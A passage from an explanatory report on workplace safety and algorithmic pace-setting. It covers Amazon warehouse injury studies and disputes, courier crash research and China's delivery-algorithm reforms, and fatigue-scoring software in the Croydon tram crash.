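|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, sections 19(3)(c1) and 21A(1) | Any business using a digital work system | Duty to ensure safety | What is reasonably practicable | No start date announced |
| New South Wales, section 21A(2) | The same | Duty to assess risk | Covers only the allocation of work | No start date announced |
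| California, AB 316 | Anyone who develops, modifies or uses AI | Removal of a defence | All other defences remain | Yes, since January 2026 |
| California, AB 701 | Large warehouse employers | Duty to disclose quotas and ban on quotas that prevent breaks or safe work | No maximum pace | Yes, since January 2022 |
| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 12 | Digital labour platforms | Duty to assess risk and ensure safety | Employed platform workers only | Through national law, due by 2 December 2026 |
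| EU Platform Work Directive, automated decisions | Digital labour platforms | Duty to have humans oversee | Platform work only | Through national law, due by 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI | Duty to have humans oversee | High-risk uses only | No, due 2 December 2027 for employment |

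## What do studies of computer-paced warehouses show about injuries?

Laws on warehouse quotas and digital work systems assume that software can injure workers by setting too fast a pace. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from Amazon's warehouses. In 2023, the company had more than 740,000 workers in over 1,000 US warehouses. Amazon tracks their work closely and must report injuries to the federal safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which publishes the figures for each site.

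### How software sets and enforces the pace

Consider a woman who picks items for customers' orders. In a traditional warehouse she walks along the shelves with a scanner. In a robotic one she stands at a workstation while machines bring tall containers of goods to her. In both, the software typically controls her pace in these steps:

1. It tells her which item to pick next and where to find it.
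2. She scans the item, which updates the stock record and also logs the time.
3. The software counts her scans to calculate her rate, the number of items she picks per hour. It can also compare the time she takes over each item with the time allowed, which Amazon calls "takt time".
4. It adds up the longer gaps between scans as idle time, or "time off task".
5. It compares her figures with a target or with other workers' figures.
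6. If she falls short, an automated system starts a disciplinary process that can end in dismissal.

The Amazon terms and the automated discipline come from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Democratic-led majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP). At a target of 300 items an hour, the picker has 12 seconds for each item, so a six-minute trip to the toilet puts her 30 items behind.

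Amazon told the committee much the same thing it had said in the California quota case, that it bases its expectations on what the team at each site achieves in a given week, adjusted for the season. A target of this kind has no upper limit. If a site warns the slowest 5 of its 100 pickers every week, and all 100 work 10% faster to avoid a warning, 5 of them still get one, and the pace has risen without any manager deciding to raise it.

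### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) is the most detailed published study of warehouse robots and injuries. It covers annual injury records from 2016 to 2020 at 141 Amazon fulfilment centres, the warehouses that store goods and pack orders. It counts an injury as severe if the worker missed at least a day of work, as with most broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe injuries were mostly sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems that left the worker able to do some kind of job.

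Robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe injuries than traditional ones. Relative risk is the injury rate in the exposed group divided by the rate in a comparable unexposed group. Here it is 0.60 for severe injuries and 1.77 for non-severe injuries.

Whether robots raise or lower total injuries depends on the mix of severe and non-severe injuries beforehand. If a traditional warehouse has 4 severe and 2 non-severe injuries per 100 workers each year, these relative risks would change them to 2.4 and 3.5, and the total would barely change, from 6 to about 5.9. If it starts with 3 of each, the total would rise from 6 to about 7.1.

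Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in minor injuries to the faster pace in robotic warehouses. To test this, they looked at Amazon's busiest periods, such as Prime Day and Black Friday. During those periods, sprains and strains rose more in robotic warehouses than in traditional ones, relative to injuries such as cuts, fractures and bruises. More careful recording of injuries at robotic sites all year round would not explain this pattern.

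George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) also describes an analysis of thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting", but some reported having to pick two to three times as many items as workers at traditional sites. The work was also more repetitive, and some said they burned out.

The study does not prove that robots caused all of these differences, because Amazon decided which warehouses would get robots, and those sites may differ from the others in their buildings, goods and workforce. Whether an injury counts as severe also depends partly on the employer. A sprained back is non-severe if the warehouse finds the worker a desk job, but severe if it sends them home for a day.

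That may explain why an earlier investigation by the news organisation Reveal seemed to reach the opposite result. In 2020 Reveal examined internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses and found injury rates 50% higher at those with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). Reveal counted an injury as serious if it led to restricted duties, whereas Burtch and colleagues would count it as non-severe if the worker missed no days. Amazon disputed Reveal's classification and said its generous recovery time inflated the figures.

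*Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) summarizes research on industrial robots elsewhere, which is also mixed. Robots reduced work injuries in the United States and Germany, and workers' compensation claims in South Korea, especially claims for permanent disabilities. In Norwegian manufacturing, however, they increased sick leave, and muscle and joint problems were concentrated among manual workers doing routine jobs. These findings are broadly consistent with the warehouse study, because a robot can take over the task most likely to maim someone and leave the most repetitive task to a person.

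### What workers report

Injury records miss pain that workers never report. For *Pain Points* (2023), Gutelius and Pinto of the University of Illinois Chicago's Center for Urban Economic Development surveyed Amazon workers online. The 98-question survey drew responses from 1,484 people at 451 sites in 42 states (Fortune, 2023). Of these, 41% said they had been injured on the job.

Fortune also reported that 69% of the workers surveyed had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion, and 34% had done so at least three times. CBS News' *Nearly half of Amazon warehouse workers suffer injuries and burnout, survey shows* instead reports the 69% as a share of injured workers only.

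CBS News noted that the survey's 41% was nearly six times the injury rate in some earlier reports. Much of that gap exists because the survey counted any injury a person had had while working for Amazon, including ones too minor to report, whereas official rates count the more serious injuries recorded in a single year. People in pain may also have been more willing to answer an online survey about their health.

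Gutelius and Pinto concluded that intense monitoring and a rapid pace contributed to workers' physical and mental harm, according to Prism's *A new report found that 41% of Amazon workers have been injured* (2023). Their survey of Amazon workers is good evidence that pain is common and that many workers blame the pace. It is weaker evidence that the pace is the cause, because workers reported both the pressure and their injuries themselves, and the survey had no comparison group from other warehouses.

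### Amazon's own studies of pace

The Senate committee's staff spent 18 months investigating Amazon's warehouses and interviewed 135 workers. Amazon gave the investigators 285 documents and no emails. Nearly half of the documents were training materials for first-aid staff. Some of the most useful evidence in the committee staff's report comes from two internal Amazon projects.

Amazon started Project Soteria in 2020 to find the causes of warehouse injuries. During the pandemic the company had temporarily stopped disciplining workers for being too slow and had given them more time off. The team found that both changes reduced the risk of injury and asked Amazon to make them permanent. Senior leaders refused, citing concern about "negatively impacting rate/productivity" and late deliveries. They then told the team to look for ways to maximise productivity without increasing injuries.

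Two years later the team again found a link between speed and injuries and proposed a slower pace for the jobs it had studied. Amazon rejected that too. The company had asked a second team to check the findings, and that team suggested that injuries reflected workers' own "frailty".

According to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, Project Elderwand estimated in 2021 that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, or about one every 19 seconds, before the risk of a lower-back injury increased. If each pick counts as one movement, someone picking 300 items an hour would reach that limit after about six and a half hours. The team also designed a way to keep workers below the limit, but Amazon did not adopt it after testing its effect on "customer experience". Workers told the Senate staff that they regularly exceeded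 the limit.

Amazon disputes this account of both projects. It says its economists found Soteria's methods flawed and it never used the results. It describes Elderwand as a trial of forced breaks, which did not work. The Senate staff also reported that short breaks had no effect on muscle and joint injuries, but in their account Amazon kept using the breaks in place of the limit.

Soteria is the closest thing to an experiment on enforcement, because the discipline stopped while the buildings and machines stayed the same. But order volumes, staffing and distancing rules also changed during the pandemic, and Amazon has not published the data outsiders would need to separate the effects.

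Even if the studies do not settle the scientific question, they could matter in an English or Australian negligence claim, because a warning from an employer's own staff counts against the employer much as a manufacturer's warning counts against a hospital. The employer could defend itself by showing that it had good reason to reject the warning, so a court would want to see how the second team reached its conclusions.

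### How high is Amazon's injury rate?

The usual measure in the United States is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. An injury is recordable if it needs more than first aid, or leads to time off, restricted duties or a transfer to another job. A warehouse with 1,000 full-time workers and 65 recordable injuries has a rate of 6.5.

The Senate staff calculated Amazon's injury rate from the company's OSHA filings. The table shows it alongside the Bureau of Labor Statistics' rate for all US warehouses with at least 1,000 workers, Amazon's preferred comparison group.

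| Year | Amazon | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon's injury rate fell again in 2024, according to The Star's *Amazon claims warehouses are getting safer. Critics say progress is too slow* (2025). The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, put the rate at 6.0 in *Failure to Deliver* (2025). It also calculated that Amazon's serious injury rate was nearly twice that of other warehouses, and that 38% of Amazon's US workers were at sites where the overall rate had risen since 2023.

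Amazon emphasises that its injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023. The Senate staff replied that 2019 was an unusually bad year, with a rate 24% higher than in 2017. From 2017 to 2023, the rate fell by only about 10%.

The comparison with other warehouses is also disputed. The bureau's average injury rate for warehouses of all sizes was 4.8 in 2023, well below Amazon's 6.54. Amazon says it should be compared with large warehouses because the warehouses in its comparison average 1,400 workers. But Amazon employs nearly 80% of the people who work in US warehouses of that size, so the average for large warehouses largely reflects Amazon's own injury rate.

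The figures in the table are not fully consistent, either. If Amazon's large warehouses had its average rate of 6.54 in 2023, other large warehouses would have needed an implausibly low rate, below 1, to bring the average down to 5.4. Either Amazon's large sites are safer than its small ones, or the bureau's survey estimates do not match the companies' filings. The Senate staff avoided this problem by calculating the rate for all non-Amazon warehouses from the same OSHA filings, and found that Amazon's rate was nearly double theirs in every year from 2017 to 2023.

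Differences in the work could explain part of that gap. Picking single items for online shoppers involves far more reaching and bending than moving pallets by forklift, whether or not a computer sets the pace. Amazon also points out that its delivery operations, which the bureau counts separately, had a rate of 6.3 in 2023 against an industry average of 9.7.

Injury rates also depend on how companies report injuries. Amazon says the rate of injuries that cost a worker at least one day fell by 75% between 2019 and 2023, far more than its total injury rate. Safer work could explain this, but so could moving more injured people to light duties. The Nation (2024) reported a calculation by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, that 5.1 of every 100 Amazon workers had an injury leading to light duty, compared with 1.6 at other warehouses. Amazon replied that the categories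 are "subjective" and that its competitors use different reporting codes.

The Senate staff suspected that Amazon's on-site first-aid centres kept some injuries out of the records by delaying referrals to outside doctors. Amazon denies this and says OSHA found only small clerical errors. If the staff are right, Amazon's true rate is higher than the table shows, but the gap with other companies also depends on how many injuries those companies fail to record.

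### The federal settlement and the Washington State cases

OSHA cited several Amazon warehouses in 2023 for ergonomic hazards, meaning work that strains the body through heavy lifting, awkward postures or repetition. It sought an order covering the company's sites nationwide. In a December 2024 settlement announced by the U.S. Department of Labor, Amazon agreed to follow a company-wide ergonomics plan and pay $145,000, more than 90% of the original penalties. OSHA and Amazon are to meet twice a year to discuss injury trends and pilot projects. OSHA can still inspect and take action if Amazon breaks the agreement or if OSHA believes further feasible measures would reduce the risks. Because the case settled, no federal judge decided whether the work was unlawfully dangerous.

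Washington State, which enforces its own safety law, challenged the pace of work directly in March 2022, when it fined Amazon $60,000 over a warehouse in Kent. Inspectors found that 10 of the 12 work processes they examined there created a serious risk of back, shoulder, wrist and knee injuries, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (2022). The state accused Amazon of knowingly putting workers at risk.

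Amazon appealed against that citation and three others, which together covered sites in DuPont, Kent and Sumner. In July 2024, after a hearing that lasted about a year, Judge Stephen Pfeifer of the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals cancelled all four. According to Amazon's account in Insurance Journal (2024), he found that the state had too little evidence that the pace was hazardous. The Washington Retail Association's *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (2024) adds that he saw no substantial link between high injury rates and particular jobs. The full board upheld his decision in October 2024 (The Bulletin, *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial*, 2024).

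The ruling is the strongest point in Amazon's favour. The judge heard weeks of evidence from workers, ergonomists and other experts, which Amazon says included testimony about Soteria's flaws, while the Senate staff had little from the company. But the state had to prove its case, and its failure to do that at a few sites does not show that the same pace is safe elsewhere. A high injury rate for a whole building also does not show which jobs are hurting people, and the judge apparently thought the state had not shown this by other means.

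The department also issued citations outside that ruling. In August 2023 it proposed fines of $85,800 over the pace of work at a Spokane warehouse, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries. It later cited Amazon in Sumner, saying delivery drivers had too little time to lift packages properly while loading their vans, The Columbian reported. Amazon disagreed and said it was appealing.

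### Robots, quotas or monitoring?

A warehouse that introduces robots usually changes several things at once. Machines take over the walking and some of the lifting, while workers get a narrower task and a higher target. The technology can also collect more detailed data on each worker. In *Unfulfilled*, a study of robots that work alongside warehouse staff, Kowalski (2025) notes the concern that they reduce workers' autonomy and allow more intrusive control. The 77% rise in minor injuries therefore reflects all these changes together, and Burtch and colleagues can attribute only part of it to pace.

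Amazon argues that pace cannot be the cause of injuries, because it has delivered orders faster every year while its injury rate has fallen. But it attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers and cutting out steps, and says it has not pushed people harder. If so, delivery times don't measure how fast pickers work, and the trend cannot show whether faster picking is safe. The large differences between Amazon's sites are a better reason for caution about blaming pace. One warehouse in Spokane had 27 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2023, about four times the company's average, so local conditions must matter a great deal too.

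Together, the studies indicate that fast, repetitive work in robotic warehouses probably causes more sprains and strains, even as the robots prevent some severe injuries. There is less evidence that automated tracking and discipline add to the harm, and most of it comes from Soteria and from workers' own accounts. None of the studies compares a pace set by software with the same pace set by a supervisor, so they cannot show that software is more dangerous in itself.

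Software lets an employer hold every worker to the target all day, which no supervisor on the warehouse floor could do. It can also make the work less physically demanding. Amazon says its algorithms now direct workers to pick and stow items between mid-thigh and shoulder height where possible, and that this has reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. A program that counts every pick could also stop sending items to a worker who had reached 1,940 in a shift.

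## What do studies of gig platforms show about crashes and injuries?

Food delivery and ride-hailing apps set the pace of work much as warehouse software does, but the work takes place in traffic, where a courier who hurries may hit a car or a pedestrian. Platforms treat many of these workers as contractors, so researchers seldom have injury records like the ones Amazon must file.

### How an app directs a courier

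When a customer orders a meal, the platform's software picks a courier, who may already be carrying another order, and predicts how long the delivery should take. In China the countdown starts as soon as the customer orders, according to *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Platforms record whether each courier was on time and collect customers' ratings. They can use both to decide who gets bonuses and better orders, and whose account to close (known as deactivation).

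Suppose a platform promises delivery in 30 minutes. The courier needs 12 minutes to reach the restaurant and collect the food, and 5 minutes to park and climb the stairs. That leaves 13 minutes for a 4-kilometre ride, an average of about 18 km/h. If the kitchen is 5 minutes late, he has 8 minutes for the ride and must average 30 km/h, which is faster than Chinese rules allow for e-bikes.

Each part of the system could make crashes more or less likely:

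| Feature | How it could cause crashes | How it could prevent them |
|---|---|---|
| Order assignment | Couriers juggle several orders or answer alerts while riding | Easier orders for new couriers, and no alerts on the move |
| Predicted delivery time | Couriers rush when it ignores slow kitchens, red lights or rain | Extra time for each of these |
| Pay and bonuses | Pay per delivery rewards long hours, and rain bonuses draw couriers onto slippery roads | Hourly pay, or bonuses for obeying traffic rules |
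| Ratings | Couriers speed to avoid a bad review | Ignoring delays that the courier could not prevent |
| Suspension and deactivation | Couriers speed to keep their accounts | Compulsory rest after a long shift |

### What couriers say

Couriers often blame the app for risky riding. In The Week's *Apps pressure delivery riders into courting danger* (2026), researchers in Sydney describe interviewing ten Uber Eats riders and identifying six features of the platform that encouraged it, including multiple orders, slow kitchens, bonuses and customer reviews.

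Futurism reports that an American study of online forums for DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats drivers found the main work-related reason for speeding was the on-time delivery rate, because drivers who miss too many targets face deactivation. *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, a computer analysis of riders' own words, found that running red lights was one of the most prominent topics. Many riders said they would stop breaking traffic rules if they had enough time.

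These accounts show how a deadline could lead to a crash, but not how often it does. Ten interviews are too few to estimate a rate, people who post on forums may be unusually unhappy, and a rider who has run a red light has a reason to blame the app.

### How often couriers crash

The most detailed recent figures come from *Sicher unterwegs auf zwei Rädern*, an online survey of 709 riders in Germany that Anke, Heintzen and colleagues conducted for the German Road Safety Council. Most rode for the platform Lieferando, 78% were direct employees of a platform, and 87% received at least part of their pay by the hour. In the previous twelve months, 38% had crashed at least once, and the group averaged 0.91 crashes per rider.

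After adjusting for working hours, the researchers estimated that every 100 full-time riders had about 30 crashes a year that kept the rider off work for more than three days. Amazon's US warehouses had 6.5 recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2023, including many milder ones. The German estimate is rough because it relies on volunteers' memories, but the gap is very large.

Hourly pay therefore does not make the job safe. A Milan survey cited by Kavta et al. (2025) found that 39% of riders had crashed in the past year, almost the same share as in Germany.

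Among the German riders who had ever crashed, 72% blamed a slippery surface for at least one crash and only 6% blamed using a phone. In the same study's model of crash rates for 418 riders, each step up a scale of how often they rode in bad weather was associated with a 37% higher crash rate. Weekly hours and self-reported rule-breaking had no clear effect.

The result on hours is odd, because a rider who spends twice as long on the road should have more crashes per month. Riders with long hours may be safer per hour, or the researchers' rough estimate of hours may have hidden the link. The finding on rule-breaking counts against the idea that hurried riders crash because they run red lights. Haste may still matter, since a wet tram track is more dangerous at speed and the model did not include delivery targets. When asked about traffic violations at work, 36% of riders linked them to delivery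 times and the app's demands.

More experienced riders also seemed to crash less often. Among riders who had ever crashed, those in their first year averaged about five crashes a year, compared with about one for those with more than four years in the job. Riders who crash often may quit, which would exaggerate the benefit of experience.

*Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China* (Xu, Ru and colleagues, 2026) reviews 47 sources on couriers in China and similar platform workers, and describes longer hours than most of the German riders worked. In a 2023 study from Guangzhou, riders worked a median of 63 hours a week, and 41% had symptoms of accumulated fatigue. Another 2023 study found a higher risk of injury among riders who had heavier workloads and depended more on platform income. Most of the studies questioned riders only once, so they cannot show whether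 the long hours came before the injuries.

Older official counts show a rapid rise in injuries. Shanghai police recorded 117 crashes involving parcel and food couriers in all of 2017 and 325 in the first half of 2019, when the crashes caused 5 deaths and 324 injuries (TechNode's *上半年上海快递、外卖行业交通事故325起 饿了么占34.2%* (2019)). In New South Wales, serious injuries involving food couriers rose from 2 in 2017 to 75 in 2020, according to The Week. Neither count adjusts for growth in the number of couriers, so the risk per courier may have risen much less.

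### Does the platform cause the crashes?

A few studies compare places with and without a platform instead of surveying riders. China's largest delivery platform reached different cities at different times, and *Algorithm-Driven Delivery and Urban Traffic Externalities* (2026) compares the change in traffic accidents in cities it had reached with the change in cities it had not. Accidents rose significantly after the platform arrived. They rose more where the algorithm caused more friction, where customers were less patient and where riders were more financially vulnerable.

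This is stronger evidence than a survey, because it uses accidents rather than opinions and compares each city with others over the same period. But a platform brings thousands of extra scooters as well as an algorithm, and the added traffic could cause more crashes even if deadlines were generous. The differences between cities suggest that time pressure also contributes to the increase, but they don't show how much.

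Research on ride-hailing has the same limitation. In 114 Chinese cities between 2005 and 2017, the arrival of ride-hailing was associated with a 5.6% increase in road crashes. Some of the increase came from passengers switching from buses to cars, which would have happened regardless of how the app treated its drivers.

To isolate the algorithm's effect on crashes and injuries, researchers would need to study a platform that changed its deadlines or penalties while its couriers and orders stayed much the same. Chinese platforms have made many such changes.

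### China changes the algorithms

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published an article called "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System". Its reporter, Lai Youxuan, found that the longest time allowed for a 3-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. After a public outcry, the platform Ele.me let customers offer couriers a few extra minutes, and its larger rival Meituan promised eight minutes' leeway.

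In July 2021, seven Chinese government bodies told platforms to relax delivery times and not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assess couriers. In November 2024, the internet regulator and three other bodies began a campaign that warned platforms against cutting delivery times in ways that increase traffic violations and accidents.

In December 2024, three months after a 55-year-old courier collapsed and died in Hangzhou, Meituan and Ele.me said they would force couriers offline after excessive shifts (Caixin, *China’s Food Delivery Giants to Introduce Mandatory Rest Breaks for Riders*, 2024). Meituan's app now suggests a break after 8 hours and logs the courier off after 12 (云飞, *美团推进算法治理优化*, 2026). The app counts only time with an order in hand, and a courier can switch to another platform. The daily limit would also allow 84 hours a week, far more than the 63 that was typical in Guangzhou.

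Meituan began replacing fines for late deliveries in 2022 for dedicated couriers and in December 2024 for freelance couriers, starting in Quanzhou (赵 (2026), in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商，覆盖2500万人*). Late couriers now lose points, and those with too few must take training or stop accepting orders for a time.

*抽成降了、超时免罚了、判责有人管了* (陆 and 陈, 2026) describes a similar system for freelancers at Taobao Flash, the successor to Ele.me. A courier starts with 70 points, earns a bonus above 75 and loses up to 2 points for a late delivery. A courier on 76 points could therefore fall to 74 after one late delivery and lose the bonus, so lateness can still cost money.

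In November 2026, the national trade union federation announced that 18 delivery, freight and ride-hailing platforms had signed agreements on their algorithms and work rules, covering more than 25 million workers. By then, Meituan and Taobao Flash had abolished late fines.

**Time limits.** A courier in Tianjin told Xinhua that orders with a normal limit of 30 minutes got about 50 in heavy rain. Some platforms pay extra for deliveries in the rain. Longer limits let couriers slow down, but the extra pay encourages more of them to work on slippery roads, where the German riders most often crashed.

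Meituan has also added time to deliveries based on the average red-light wait at each junction, but a courier who runs the light keeps the extra time. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) describes a system, started in parts of Suzhou in July 2026, that instead records how long each courier actually waits and adds that time to the deadline. Stopping then doesn't use up delivery time, although a courier paid per delivery can still fit in more orders by running the light.

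The platforms have released little evidence on whether these measures prevent crashes. After some pilot cities dropped late fines, the share of late orders rose by about 0.8% and complaints fell by 12%, according to 中国宁波网's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026). One courier said he no longer panicked at red lights. Another said the change made little difference because he was usually on time, and that he would prefer 5 to 10 more minutes per delivery.

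Lateness may have risen only slightly because couriers did not slow down much, in which case the change probably prevented few crashes. Or the fines may never have made deliveries much faster, in which case platforms could have dropped them years earlier with little effect on lateness. Crash rates from before and after the change would help show which explanation is right, but neither the platforms nor the regulators appear to have published them.

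### South Korea's injury figures

South Korea's work-injury insurance covers couriers, so there are official figures for each company. Woowa Youths, which runs deliveries for the app Baemin, had the most approved injury claims of any company every year from 2022 to 2025, at about 2,000 a year. In the first half of 2025 it had 814 casualties, four times as many as the construction company Daewoo (전, 2026, *건설사 제친 배달앱 산재⋯제도 허점이 만든 '낙인'*). The company also had the most claims from young workers in the first eight months of 2026 (양, 2026, *청년 산업재해 신청 '우아한 청년들' 4년 연속 1위…쿠팡 계열사 2~4위*).

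These figures are counts rather than rates, so a company with more couriers will have more injuries. Many couriers also keep several apps open at once, and no rule determines which platform a crash is attributed to. A platform that helps couriers file injury claims will look more dangerous than one that does not. Still, the figures show that courier injuries are common enough to rival those in construction, an industry that governments have long regulated for safety.

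### Who owes the courier a safety duty?

Korean couriers can get insurance payments without being employees, but much of safety law does not apply to them. Woowa Youths had about 9,600 approved injuries over six years but reported the causes and its preventive measures to the labour ministry in only 283 cases, or 3%. According to 강 (2026), in *배민, 산재 9600건 중 노동부 보고는 3%뿐*, this is because couriers are not "workers" under the Labor Standards Act, so the company does not have to explain thousands of injuries that the state pays for.

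That may change, because in July 2026 the Seoul High Court became the first Korean court to recognise a platform courier as an employee (The Korea Times, *Court recognizes employee status of delivery riders for 1st time*, 2026). The case concerned dismissal and unpaid wages, not an injury, and the ruling does not reclassify every courier.

English law has a similar gap, because an employer's non-delegable duty and the 1969 Act protect only employees. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that Deliveroo riders had no employment relationship with the company for the purposes of trade union rights, partly because they could send a substitute. An injured contractor would normally have to prove ordinary negligence, for example that the platform set delivery times it knew couriers could meet only by speeding. Prosecution is easier because the duty in *Octel* protects people a business does not employ.

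A 2019 Italian law extended the duty of care to self-employed riders. Platforms must pay to follow the workplace safety code for these riders and must insure them against accidents. In 2021 Milan prosecutors announced fines of about €733 million against four delivery platforms for breaching safety rules. The New South Wales duty also covers contractors, but the safety article of the EU's Platform Work Directive does not.

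An economic model supports putting the duty on the platform. In *Reducing Traffic Incidents in Meal Deliveries*, a government chooses whom to penalise for traffic incidents, the platform sets its fees and couriers' pay, and the couriers respond. Penalising couriers does not reliably slow them down, because the platform can raise their pay, which rewards speeding again. Penalising the platform discourages it from promising unrealistic delivery times. The model predicts how penalties affect incentives. The researchers illustrated it with data from a Chinese platform but did not measure crashes after a change in the law.

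### The data that platforms keep

Public records cannot show how a courier's deadline affected a crash. Korean police recorded 12,092 crashes in 2025 in which a motorcyclist or scooter rider was at fault, but the published figures do not show how many of those riders were making deliveries. *매년 수천건 터지는 배달 산재⋯사고원인 통계조차 없다* (전, 2026) reports that the insurance agency keeps separate records and that nobody links the two sets. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether fewer claims in a given year are due to better training or better weather.

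Platforms have much of the missing data, including each courier's route, orders and remaining time. With those records, researchers could check whether couriers are more likely to crash when running late than when on time. They would also need hospital or insurance records, because couriers do not report every crash. Among the German riders whose last crash did not lead to a long absence from work, 52.5% had not told their employer about it.

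A court can order a platform to disclose its records of one injured courier's journey. Researchers would also need records of the many journeys without a crash, and no law discussed here requires platforms to share them.

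## What do studies of rostering and fatigue software show?

Most employees work to a roster that somebody else draws up, often with software. Three kinds of program affect how tired they are. A scheduler matches staff to predicted demand, a fatigue model estimates how tiring a roster will be, and an electronic logger records driving time so that inspectors can enforce limits on hours.

| Program | What goes in | What comes out | What it leaves out |
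|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Forecasts of customers or patients, staff availability and skills, labour budget, rules on hours | A roster | Sleep and fatigue, unless someone adds rules about them |
| Fatigue model | Shift times, breaks, workload, commuting time | A score for each shift | How much each worker actually slept, health, home life |
| Electronic logger | Data from the truck's engine | A record of driving hours | Whether the driver slept, and how pay affects his driving |

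### How a shift gets its score

Many British employers have used the Fatigue and Risk Index, a spreadsheet from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's main workplace safety regulator. Its fatigue score estimates the chance, as a percentage, that someone working a shift will reach 8 or 9 on a nine-point sleepiness scale, where 9 means fighting to stay awake. Full details of the calculation are not public. Cleator, Coutts and colleagues (2021), in *Fatigue, Alertness and Risk Prediction for Shift Workers*, set out the equations they believe it uses:

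1. Estimate how long the worker slept before the shift. An early start, a late finish and a short gap since the last shift each give an estimate, and the model takes the lowest. For a short gap, it subtracts commuting time and one hour for personal needs.
2. Subtract the answer from eight hours to get the sleep lost.
3. Convert lost sleep into expected performance on a reaction-time test, and adjust it for the day before.
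4. Convert that performance into a number for cumulative fatigue, C, between 0 and about one-third.
5. Work out two similar numbers, T for the time of day and J for workload and breaks.
6. Combine them: score = 100 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − J − T)].

If C is 0.15, T is 0.10 and J is 0.05, the score is 100 × (1 − 0.85 × 0.85), or about 28. On average, about 28 of every 100 people working that shift would be very sleepy at some point.

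The score does not identify those 28 people. Two drivers with the same hours get the same estimate of sleep, even if one has a new baby. The model also treats everyone as well rested at the start of the roster, and it does not cover the drive home after a shift.

Averaging across shifts also hides danger. If six shifts score 15 and the seventh scores 50, the average is only 20, although half the people on the seventh shift may struggle to stay awake. In *The development of a fatigue / risk index for shiftworkers*, HSE therefore tells planners to look at each shift's score, not the average.

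### The Croydon tram crash

Early on 9 November 2016, a tram in Croydon, south London, entered a 20 km/h curve at 73 km/h and overturned. Seven passengers died and 19 people suffered serious injuries. Tram Operations Ltd, a subsidiary of FirstGroup, employed the drivers, and Transport for London (TfL) was responsible for the track and tunnels.

Drivers had complained about fatigue through a confidential reporting service in March 2014, saying that a week of very early shifts followed by a week of very late ones increased the risk of microsleeps (brief, involuntary periods of sleep). According to Inside Croydon's *Drivers warned of fatigue risks two years before tram crash* (2017), the operator replied that it used the HSE index to find problems such as early-to-late rotation, and that none had come up in the current roster. City A.M.'s *Transport for London aware of Croydon tram fatigue problem*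 reported that an audit that year found the company was managing hours worked rather than fatigue.

In *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017), the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, examined both the base roster and the shifts drivers actually worked. It found that 465 of the 686 duties on the base roster had none of the fatigue factors listed in the rail regulator's guidance. But the base roster left out overtime. In a four-week sample from before the crash, 42% of drivers had worked at least one rest day, and overtime sometimes produced 12 shifts in a row, which a fatigue score based only on the base roster would have missed.

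RAIB also sent a questionnaire to all 146 drivers. Of the 59 who replied, 48 said the roster was somewhat or definitely a cause of fatigue. Tired drivers may have been more likely to reply, but those 48 were about a third of all the drivers.

It is less clear whether fatigue caused the crash. The driver had started work at 04:53 after two similar shifts and two days off, and the investigators found nothing exceptional in his hours. They thought he had probably lost awareness in a long tunnel where he had little to do, and that a microsleep was possible.

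His case also shows how far an estimate of sleep can be from how long one person slept. The equations of Cleator and colleagues estimate about 5.2 hours' sleep for anyone who starts work at 04:53. The driver said he normally got five and a half to six hours. But somebody had manually downloaded a work document to his phone at about 23:00, and his alarm went off at 03:20. If he was awake until then, he slept for less than four and a half hours.

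A criminal court later heard more evidence. Both companies pleaded guilty under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the provision used against Octel, and a jury acquitted the driver. Fraser (2023) said in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Fraser* that there was "very little credible evidence" that the driver had fallen asleep. Experts for both sides had agreed that he most likely became disoriented in a badly lit tunnel with no signs. The judge said the core failure was the absence of any risk assessment. He fined TfL £10 million and the operator £4 million, according to ORR's *TfL fined £10m and TOL fined £4m for Croydon tram crash failings* (2023).

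The case shows that an employer used a fatigue score to answer a complaint from the people who worked the shifts, but the convictions do not establish that the score contributed to the seven deaths. An employer has to operate a safe system of work as well as design one, and a claimant could treat such a complaint as a warning that the system was failing.

After the crash, the operator's consultants put its rosters through SAFTE-FAST, a rival tool that shows how fatigue builds up during a shift. Stewart (2019), an official at the rail regulator, told RAIB in a letter that the tool rated the rosters "in the effective range". The operator rewrote them anyway to end seven-day runs and ease the change between early and late shifts, taking account of drivers' views and data from devices that monitored their alertness. The tool may have missed something, or part of the fatigue may have come from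 outside the roster. Of the 59 drivers who answered the questionnaire, 29 said that balancing work and home had contributed to their fatigue at the controls.

### What regulators say about relying on a score

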